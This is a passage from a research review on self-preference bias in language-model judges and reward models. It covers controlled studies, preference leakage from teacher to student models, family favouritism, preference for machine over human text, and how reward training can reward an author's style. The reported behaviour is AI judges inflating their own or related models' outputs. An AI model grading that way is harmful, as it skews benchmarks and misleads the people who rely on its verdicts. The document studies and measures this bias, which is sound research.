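The smallest Qwen model, which had the very high DBG score, was guessing: it gave the same support, about 50%, to its own losing answers and to other models' losing answers. Llama-3.3-70B favoured itself strongly on MMLU but not at all on maths, so a single self-preference figure for a model can be misleading.

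The paper's headline figure is that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. To get this figure, the percentage drop from the harmful rate in the first column to the difference in the last column is calculated for each combination of judge and task, then averaged. The 89.6% average covers the 50 combinations other than news summaries, and including the four news results raises it to 93.5%. Each combination counts equally, whether it is based on 20 questions or more than 2,000. Where a judge supported other models' answers more than its own, the drop exceeds 100%, which offsets smaller drops elsewhere.

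Across those 50 combinations, judges gave their own worse answers 39% support on average, about five percentage points more than the 34% they gave other models' worse answers. The difference was positive and statistically significant in 28 of all 54 combinations, compared with about three expected by chance alone.

The surviving effects are largest in some of the bigger models. On MMLU the difference rises steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.3 at 7 billion, 12.9 at 14 billion, 17.1 at 32 billion and 19.3 at 72 billion. Qwen2.5-72B also favoured itself on code, by 10.3 points. Its 20 points on maths rest on only 20 questions, because it made few mistakes. So the trend that Chen, Wei and colleagues reported holds up for this family, with much smaller numbers. (Part of the gap between their 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on maths and the 54.1% here may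 come from counting verdicts in one case and averaging probabilities in the other.)

### How well matched are the answers?

Two answers that both lost to a third may not be equally bad. In maths, the judge may repeat the mistake from its own answer when marking, and so prefer its wrong result to another model's different wrong result because it believes its own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacement answers with the same final result as the judge's. Averaged over maths, MMLU and code, the difference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, hardly changed for Qwen2.5-32B, at just under 12, and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. Belief in a particular wrong result therefore doesn't fully explain these models' preference, though the size of the preference depends a good deal on the choice of replacements.

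For open questions, the match depends on gold labels that other models produced. The team used the same three gold judges as Chen, Wang and colleagues for AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness. If these judges favour the same style, they will label some better answers as worse, and a model that correctly prefers its own answer will seem to show harmful self-preference. The results for the larger Qwen models on maths, MMLU and code don't have this problem because they rely on answer keys and program tests.

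News summaries are the most doubtful case. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had used them in a 2024 study to argue that models recognise and favour their own text. With the control, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave other models' losing summaries more support than their own, by 18 to 23 points on two collections of news articles. The two models might disfavour their own summaries, but the replacements could also have been better. Those used for GPT-4 were written by newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have lost only narrowly. If GPT-5, which supplied the gold labels, favours summaries by its predecessors, theirs would lose only when they were clearly worse, and the judges would be right to prefer the replacements. The reversal is good evidence against a large self-preference on this task, but weak evidence that the GPT models disfavour themselves.

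### Equally good answers

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at near-ties instead of errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions scores from 0 to 10, and the team treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. They counted how often each model picked its own answer over an equally good one regardless of which was shown first. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model picked a given answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair.

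LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of such pairs against a baseline of 43%, a preference of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, so it disfavoured itself by 23 points. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three showed little preference either way.

At least one of the three was not a fair judge, though. For pairs written by two other models, the baseline should be about half the share of pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, because each consistent verdict picks one of the two answers. Llama-3.2-3B had a baseline of 0.7%, so its verdict must have changed with the order of the answers in nearly 99% of the pairs. That leaves almost no room for any preference to appear.

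The two scoring models also differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin for calling answers equal, so some of the "equal" pairs probably differed in quality. When three human experts grouped answers by quality, focusing on hard cases, their groups matched the automatic classification for 80% of the pairs.

Yang's team did not run the wrong-answer control. Their baseline serves a similar purpose, because the same judge also compares answers by other models, but it doesn't test what happens when an answer is wrong. A judge that always picks its own answer in a tie may still pick the better answer when there is one. But the preference would distort a ranking of models that are close in ability.

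### Checklists

Judges might show less favouritism when they answer narrow questions. In rubric-based evaluation, a judge decides whether a response meets each criterion on a list, such as "contains no commas" or "passes this test". Pombal, Rei and Martins tested twelve judges this way in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A program can check the criteria in two of their benchmarks, IFEval (following instructions) and LiveCodeBench (writing code).

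They took the criteria that a response failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own responses by its average error rate on responses from unrelated families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval most ratios were slightly above 1, and few were statistically distinguishable from it. On code they varied widely:

| Judge | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | Share of all its verdicts that were correct |
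|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.8 | 65% |

A ratio can be large because its denominator is small. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20, but it may still be the most accurate judge. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges on this benchmark.

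GPT-5's failures may also be subtler than those of weaker models, which would make them harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often all twelve judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three groups of harder programs, so subtle errors explain some of its ratio of 20, but not most of it. They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly able model at a time, using only criteria that both had failed, which is close to the control that Roytburg and colleagues used. The preference shrank in places but never disappeared. They made this comparison only for GPT-5, so it is the only judge here whose preference has been shown to persist under a similar control.

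In HealthBench, which tests medical advice, people wrote the criteria, but a majority vote of five models had to substitute for the correct verdicts. GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 points more on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would explain, enough to change the order of leading models. Comparing it only with models of similar quality lowered its self-preference ratio from 1.54 to 1.38. The same step lowered Qwen3-235B's ratio from 1.12 to 0.95, which removed its preference. On IFEval, judges that chose between two whole responses showed considerably more self-preference than judges that worked through a checklist.

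### Newer judges

Most of these judges are now at least a generation behind the leading models. Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested newer judges and found opposite results.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing from the task. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi had the largest gap, giving its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored, the average self-preference was 0.18 points.

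Even this came from two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores. Such a judge does not mark down its own poor selections, which looks like favouritism next to stricter judges. Without these two, the average was 0.003 points. Individual judges may still have preferences that the average hides, since the researchers found substantial variation between judges when they estimated a separate bias for each one.

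With real prose, the preference is plain. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, again without names. The researchers compared the place that a judge gave its own answer with the average place that the other seven judges gave the same answer. In the table, the researchers' own-answer win rates have been converted into average places, where 1 is best:

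| Judge | Own answer's win rate in its own ranking | Place it gives its own answer | Place the other seven give that answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
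| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate, but mostly because the other judges also rate its answers highly. GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower win rate but three times the bias. Someone who used Sol as the only judge would conclude its answers were close to the best of the eight, while the other judges rank them in the middle.

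The average difference was 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients it was about half that. A small part of the figure is an artefact of ranking, because when the other judges move their own answers up, they push everyone else's down. If all eight judges otherwise agreed, each would only have to move its own answers up by 1.07 places to produce a difference of 1.22. Even 1.07 places is large compared with the gaps between the models, since the five in the middle of the overall ranking were only 1.25 places apart.

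This design compares how different judges rate the same answer, unlike the wrong-answer control, which compares how one judge rates different answers. It shows that each judge rates its own answers higher than other judges do, but not which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol may give more weight to a quality that its own answers tend to have, and doctors might agree with that weighting. Physicians were still reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published, so they could not say how much of the 1.22-place difference was a mistake.

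## Why do AI judges favour their own and related models' text?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for self-preference. A judge may recognise its own text and favour it for that reason, in which case only text it takes for its own should benefit. It may favour any text it finds predictable, which usually includes its own, and this should help anyone who writes predictably. Or it may favour text that shares its style or opinions, so that anyone who agrees with the judge should benefit. Experiments so far suggest that judges respond to both style and agreement, and can do so without identifying the author.

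### Training models to recognise themselves

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested the recognition explanation by changing how well models could recognise their own text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it chose which summary was better and which one it had written. They recorded the probability it gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and the other two models did worse.

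The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles. Both models' recognition accuracy rose above 90%. Their self-preference also rose, roughly linearly with recognition accuracy, even though the training examples included no questions about quality. The same happened when the researchers trained the models on one news collection and tested them on the other.

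To test whether fine-tuning had changed the models' preferences for some other reason, the researchers trained further copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to answer "1" every time or at random. Recognition and preference followed the same linear relationship in these copies, whatever the training task. Fine-tuning also hadn't made the models write better summaries. Judges gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the old ones, where 0.5 means no preference.

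Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a straight-line relationship between recognition and preference doesn't show that recognition causes preference. A model that always picks the first summary scores 0.5 on both after averaging over the two orders. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 changed its preference when the order was swapped in 58% of pairs, and Llama 2 did so in 89%. Training that makes a model's answers depend on the texts would move both scores away from 0.5. If the model uses the same features of the text to answer both questions, the scores would move in the same direction even though neither causes the other.

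A model's preference for its own text could also make it appear to recognise that text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer chose the one they thought best. Panickssery and colleagues did not control for the quality of the summaries. The GPT models' preference reversed under the wrong-answer control described earlier.

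In another test from the same experiment, the prompt labelled each summary with an author. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own even when the label was false. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or to Llama 2. This shows that a model may favour text it is told it wrote, which is different from recognising its own text unaided. In the medical study described earlier, Ansari and colleagues found that showing the judges the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference rather than increasing it, so recognition seems a poor explanation of the bias in that study.

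### Can models recognise their own text at all?

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could tell if they had written a text. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models were right 82% of the time on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they did no better than chance.

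Their guesses were far from random, though. On the longer texts, 98% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often associated high-quality writing with these two families. GPT-5's reasoning ruled out GPT-5 as the author because it had supposedly not been released yet. A model can fail this test because it lacks information about its own name or which other models exist, even if its own writing is familiar to it.

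Some models carry information about authorship internally. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment by Ackerman and colleagues in which a small Llama 3 chat model could recognise its own text in several tasks, while the base model did poorly. They found a direction in the chat model's activations that they could use to make it claim or deny having written any text it read.

Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, are much better at attribution than those Bai and colleagues tested, but no one has yet shown that they use this ability when grading. Pombal and colleagues came closer to testing this. They asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each of their own outputs, then measured self-preference separately for claimed and unclaimed outputs. On code, judges wrongly marked failed tests as passed 1.88 times as often for programs they claimed as for unrelated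 models' programs, and 0.72 times as often for their own programs that they did not claim. The corresponding ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on medical advice, and 1.16 and 1.09 on following instructions. The code result fits the recognition explanation, but the same pattern would appear if a judge that overlooks a bug rates the program as good and claims it for that reason.

### Familiar text

A judge could favour its own text without identifying who wrote it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so if the model gives higher grades to text with low perplexity, its own text will benefit.

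Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers, its own with a perplexity of 3 and another with a perplexity of 6. If the judge deducts half a point for each unit of the natural logarithm of perplexity, its own answer gets an advantage of 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it will then choose its own answer 59% of the time instead of 50%. An answer with a perplexity of 3 would get the same advantage whoever wrote it.

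Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favour predictable text, using Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers by two models. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the answers and compared the judges' choices with the human votes. The human votes matter because predictable text may also be better. Four of the six judges for which they had perplexities favoured predictable answers more than people did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which they tested separately, did so as well.

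They then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. For four of the six judges, a given difference in perplexity had about the same effect in both groups, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

GPT-4 had the largest self-preference of the judges, but OpenAI did not provide the token probabilities needed to test the explanation on it. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other answer. Some of that gap may come from noise in the human votes, because GPT-4's opponents were mostly much weaker models, and a vote for the weaker model is more likely to be a mistake.

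If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would not favour its own outputs over equally predictable outputs by others. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. The self-preference ratio was close to 1 on following instructions (0.94) and medical advice (1.03), but it was 1.48 on code. This matching is rough, and a judge's own programs may still have been the most predictable in that quarter. Even so, familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation for code.

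### Same style or same answer?

A judge's own answer usually differs from its competitor's in both wording and content. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to separate the two. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and gave their reasoning. The models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The researchers focused mainly on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong.

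The researchers first had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges became less likely to recognise the answer as their own and less likely to prefer it. To check whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, the researchers showed the same pairs, including the altered answers, to judges that had written neither answer. Those judges changed their preferences much less. Human raters also compared 500 altered answers with the originals and found them equally good. The effect therefore seems to depend on a match between the wording and the judge.

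The researchers then tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both self-recognition and self-preference rose. Their explanation is that once both answers were in the judge's style, it chose the one it agreed with, which was its own because it had picked that option when it answered the question.

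A third experiment set style against opinion by showing each judge its own wrong option with supporting reasoning written by the competitor, and the competitor's correct option with supporting reasoning written by the judge. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong models prefer their own writing even when it argues against their original answer. However, the two weaker judges moved towards the option the competitor defended. Both results would also occur if judges followed the better argument, because stronger models probably write better arguments.

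Some of the harmful self-preference in this kind of test has nothing to do with authorship. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, which replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's, to three of the same five judges. The two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, no longer showed any self-preference. Llama-4-Scout still favoured its own wrong answers by about 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 25 to 53 without the control.

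Style affects judging on other tasks too. When Mahbub and Feng rewrote programs in a different coding style without changing what the programs did, judges recognised their own programs less often and judged more accurately. According to Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Chen, Wang and colleagues rewrote both answers in one style, which reduced self-preference by a third to a half. The remaining self-preference may reflect agreement on content or traces of style that survived the rewriting.

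### Preference leakage

If judges respond to style, they should also favour other models that have learned the same style. Developers often train a new "student" model on text by a stronger model, then use a strong model to grade the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the same model does both jobs or the two models are related.

The researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers to produce student models. The teachers then judged comparisons between their own students and each other's. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 64% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 36%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 28% above it. The preference leakage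 score is this percentage excess, averaged over the two judges.

The scores ranged from 13% to 37% in comparisons involving Gemini, but only from −1.5% to 2.3% between GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two judges have similar preferences. A high score means that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but it doesn't show which judge is more accurate.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data. It can be the same model, one can have been developed from the other (inheritance), or both can belong to the same family. They tested all three with Mistral students, starting from GPT-4o and Gemini:

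| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (e.g. GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (e.g. GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiments, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a new student. The judge favoured this second generation nearly as strongly as the first. The low score in the last row may have more to do with the judges than with how distantly the models are related. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker models, and less consistent verdicts would also lower the score.

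Leakage grew with the proportion of the training data that came from the related model, and there was no safe threshold. When the student learned only from the teacher's choices between answers that other models had written, the score was 5.2%. Training on the teacher's text therefore seems to pass on much more of what the judge favours than training on its choices does.

Recognition is a poor explanation for this bias. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' text, the judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A small trained classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time. The text therefore contained distinguishing patterns that the judges could not use to identify their students when asked, but that may still have affected their verdicts.

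To find out which features mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers before they were judged. Removing stylistic features lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Rewriting by a model also changes other features, so these figures don't fully separate the effect of style from that of formatting, but they suggest that surface features account for a good part of the leakage.

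### Favouring the family

Judges also favour existing models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to estimate each judge's bias towards itself and related models. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B rated its own too low. Llama and Mistral judges showed no bias towards their families. The biases were modest but could distort comparisons between models with similar scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by only 0.02 in score, about as much as the self-bias.

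Other studies have also found that judges favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues, as summarised by Żatuchin, measured a bias of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in the four families they compared. In a study of clinical answers by Philipp and colleagues, GPT judges favoured sibling models by 6.6 points and Gemma judges by 11.5 points.

Some judges favour related models' text as much as their own. Ansari and colleagues found that medical judges overrated answers from models in their family by about as much as their own. On code, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model by OpenAI, wrongly passed its own failed tests 6 times as often as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5's 9 times as often. GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot, which probably explains some of the higher figure. But if GPT-oss-120B favoured only text it recognised as its own, we would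 not expect it to favour GPT-5.

*K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on requests from working scientists, shows how this can affect a published ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its three judges, ranked the related model GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine, while the other two ranked it fourth. *K-Bench* could not determine whether this was favouritism or an honest disagreement about quality, and it calls Luna's place in the combined ranking the least trustworthy number in its results.

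### Machine text over human text

Most chat models share some habits of style, so a judge that likes its relatives' writing may also prefer machine writing in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each item they had a description by a person and others by five models. The same five models then chose which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to recommend, seeing one human and one machine description of the same item. A small group of research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written the texts. With GPT-4's descriptions, the results were:

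| Item | People chose the machine text | Models chose the machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

Żatuchin reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' public data to test whether each model especially preferred its own text. After accounting for how popular each writer was with all the judges and how much each judge liked machine text in general, the remaining preference for the judge's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a true preference of 5 points. These models, all from 2024 or earlier, mostly shared a preference for machine-written text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question matters to its business, but the data came from other researchers.

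The same analysis of an older experiment by Tan and colleagues gave a much larger figure, 14.8 points. In that experiment, models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. A model's own passage usually supports the answer the model would give without it, so this preference may have more to do with agreement than with style.

Search systems can have a similar preference. A neural retriever is a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a query. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes earlier findings that neural retrievers rank machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Older systems that match words show no consistent preference. Self-recognition cannot explain the neural retrievers' preference, because they did not write any of the passages they score.

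Researchers disagree about whether familiarity can explain why retrievers favour machine text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers learned to associate low perplexity with relevance from human text alone, before machine text was common, and that machine text now scores higher because its perplexity is lower. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested this by measuring perplexity with the retriever's own network. If the explanation were right, the lower-perplexity passage in a pair should usually have scored higher, but it did so no more often than chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares 13 retrievers on 14 datasets, points instead to the examples of relevant passages used in training.

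Machine text might also be better for the task. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter about the study by Laurito and colleagues, Yu (2025) objects that human descriptions may be less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them. The models' preference would then partly reflect quality. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer that professionals often write product descriptions, and that researchers take great care over their abstracts. The study's film summaries came from Wikipedia.

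The texts could also differ in content. The models wrote their film summaries from only the title and year, so they may have covered different parts of the plot than the human summaries did. For products, the models worked from a list of features taken from the human description, which makes the comparison fairer.

The human choices are better evidence against Yu's objection than the writers' credentials are. If GPT-4's product descriptions were better, people should have preferred them too, but they chose them only 36% of the time. Only about six people judged each kind of item, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the 53-point gap between people and models is large. People and models chose GPT-3.5's film summaries almost equally often (57% and 56% of the time), so those results give no reason to think that the models were biased.

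## How do reward models come to reward one model's style?

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, a reward model that scored responses only by author could lower its loss by favouring the author who wrote most of the better ones. Real reward models also respond to signs of quality, so how far they favour an author depends on how training divides the weight between authorship and those signs.

### Two cues for one label

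Suppose every training pair differs in two visible ways. One response has model A's style and the other does not. One response also checks its own result, and the other does not. The response in A's style is the better one in 80% of pairs, and the response with the check is the better one in 70%. If the two cues err independently of each other, 1,000 pairs split like this:

| | The check points to the better response | The check points to the worse response |
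|---|---|---|
| A's style points to the better response | 560 | 240 |
| A's style points to the worse response | 140 | 60 |

Let the reward model add a bonus $g$ for A's style and a bonus $h$ for the check. The average Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when each bonus equals the log-odds that its cue is right:

$$g = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39, \qquad h = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85.$$

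The cues conflict in 380 pairs. In each of these, the reward model scores the response in A's style 0.54 higher, which the logistic function converts to a 63% chance that it is the better response. That probability is accurate, since the response in A's style is better in 240 of the 380 pairs. But because that response gets the higher score in every conflict, the reward model makes the same choices as the rule "choose A". Learning about the check lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 without changing any of those choices.

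On new pairs in which A and its rival are equally good, this reward model is right 50% of the time, while the check alone would be right 70%. If A wrote both responses, the style bonus cancels out and the reward model is right 70% of the time. It can therefore be quite good at ranking one model's drafts but useless for comparing two models.

Two independent quality cues, each right 70% of the time, would together contribute 1.69 in log-odds, enough to outweigh style. The more signs of quality a reward model can recognise, the less its score depends on who wrote the text.

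At the other extreme, A's response may be the better one in every pair. The log-odds then have no upper limit, so training keeps raising the bonus. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the score difference. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to less than 0.01 once $d$ reaches 5, and by then the reward model can learn little more about quality from the pairs.

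### Who writes the two sides

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes where the responses in several well-known preference datasets come from. The last column below follows from those descriptions.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | What the author reveals about the label |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness part) | Mainly one 52-billion-parameter model | Little or nothing |
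| BeaverTails | One 7-billion-parameter model | Nothing |
| SafeRLHF | Three related models of different sizes | Depends on how often each one wins |
| UltraFeedback | Four models per prompt, from a pool of 17 | Depends on how often each one wins |
| Chatbot Arena | A pool of 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-4 | Depends on how often each one wins |
| Orca DPO pairs | GPT-4 (chosen) and LLaMA-13B (rejected) | Everything |

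In the mixed pools, strong models presumably win more often than weak ones, so a reward model that can identify the writer can often predict the label. Its accuracy would depend on the models' win rates, which a list of the contributing models doesn't include.

Some researchers deliberately pick the preferred response by which model wrote it. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) always chooses the larger model's response, for example a 72-billion-parameter model's over a 7-billion-parameter model's. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) applies the same recipe to reasoning problems, with models of 7 and 3 billion parameters. It also uses a second dataset in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote both responses and an automatic check of the final answer decided which to choose, so authorship could not determine the label. Both papers report that language models can improve by training on larger-over-smaller pairs.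 With this recipe, nobody has to read the responses to label them, and the larger model's response is usually better.

Wang and colleagues found that models trained on preference pairs can be less safe when a different model wrote all the chosen responses. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs with the same logistic loss used for reward models, so it needs no separate reward model. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on responses to 10,000 safety-related prompts, then gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4o rated most harmful. When GPT-4o had written every chosen response and the model itself every rejected one, an average of 54% of the trained models' answers received that rating. When the model had written both responses and a reward model had picked the better one, the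 average was 14%.

In the first case, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses almost perfectly, as would be expected if the models were learning to tell the two authors apart. The two kinds of training data gave almost the same results on general benchmarks, such as factual multiple-choice questions, so a developer who ran only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

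But the comparison changes the labelling as well as the authors. When a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool of eleven models, the figure was 22%. Mixing authors alone therefore seems to account for about 8 of the 40 percentage points. Most of the damage came when only authorship decided the label, with no check that the chosen response was the safer one.

Wang and colleagues also tried to identify the features responsible, using pairs that matched responses people had chosen with the model's own. When they evened out length, formatting or relevance to the prompt, the rate of harmful answers was between 49% and 60%, compared with 51% before. Word choice, which accounts for much of a model's recognisable style, remained a possible explanation, but they did not test it separately. A model may also learn less about its own behaviour from text that it would never have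 written.

### Machine text scores above human text

The broadest question about authorship is whether reward models score machine-written text higher than human-written text. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) scored stories by people and by GPT-4 with a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, without training it further. A random GPT-4 story outscored a random human one about 93% of the time (an AUROC of 92.8%).

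The reward model's preference for machine-written text was weaker for news and biomedical text than for stories. The AUROC for GPT-4 averaged 79.0% across all three, which implies an average of about 72% for news and biomedical text. Three other reward models also scored machine-written stories above human ones.

This judgment could be correct. Lee and colleagues argue that language models trained to produce what people prefer can surpass human writing, much as Go programs trained to win came to beat human experts. The human stories come from an online forum, and readers might well prefer GPT-4's. The gap is smaller for biomedical text, where experts wrote the human versions, which also fits this explanation.

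However, a reward model that had only learned to associate machine style with the label would give the same result. Separating the two explanations would require asking readers to choose between the same stories. If they chose GPT-4's 93% of the time, there would be no bias to explain, but if they did so 60% of the time, there would be a large one. The answer can't be assumed from other kinds of text, since people in the study by Laurito and colleagues mostly preferred GPT-4's version for papers and films but not for products.

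Length may also contribute to the gap. Fein and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant reward model, possibly the same one, and found a correlation of 0.61 between a response's length and its score. If GPT-4's stories were longer than the human ones, some of the gap would be due to length bias, not authorship.

The next step in *ReMoDetect* is better evidence for the training route. To build a detector, Lee and colleagues took human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, always marked ChatGPT's answer as better, and continued training the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The average AUROC for detecting GPT-4 text rose from 79.0% to 90.5%. It reached 97.9% after they added a penalty for changing the scores of examples from the reward model's original training, and a set of human texts partly rewritten by Llama 3, which the reward model had to rank between human and machine text.

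The final version also separated Claude 3 Opus's text from human text with an AUROC of 98.6%, although it wasn't trained on any text from Claude 3 Opus. So when the training labels mark who wrote each text, a reward model can quickly learn a style that many language models share. Ordinary preference data should have a weaker effect, because the author usually doesn't fully predict the label in that data.

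### Favouring relatives

Preference pairs are only one source of a reward model's preferences. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it begins training with that model's knowledge of language and perhaps some of its preferences.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour text by the language model they were built on. They collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu. (Tulu is the Allen Institute for AI's post-trained version of a Llama base model.) Because each reward model has its own scale, they converted the scores for each prompt into ranks. They then compared the rank that a model's responses got from related reward models with the rank the same responses got from the other reward models.

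Malik and colleagues found that each group of reward models ranked text from its own lineage higher than the other groups did, by a slight but statistically significant margin. The preference also appeared when they compared only reward models trained on the same preference data, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

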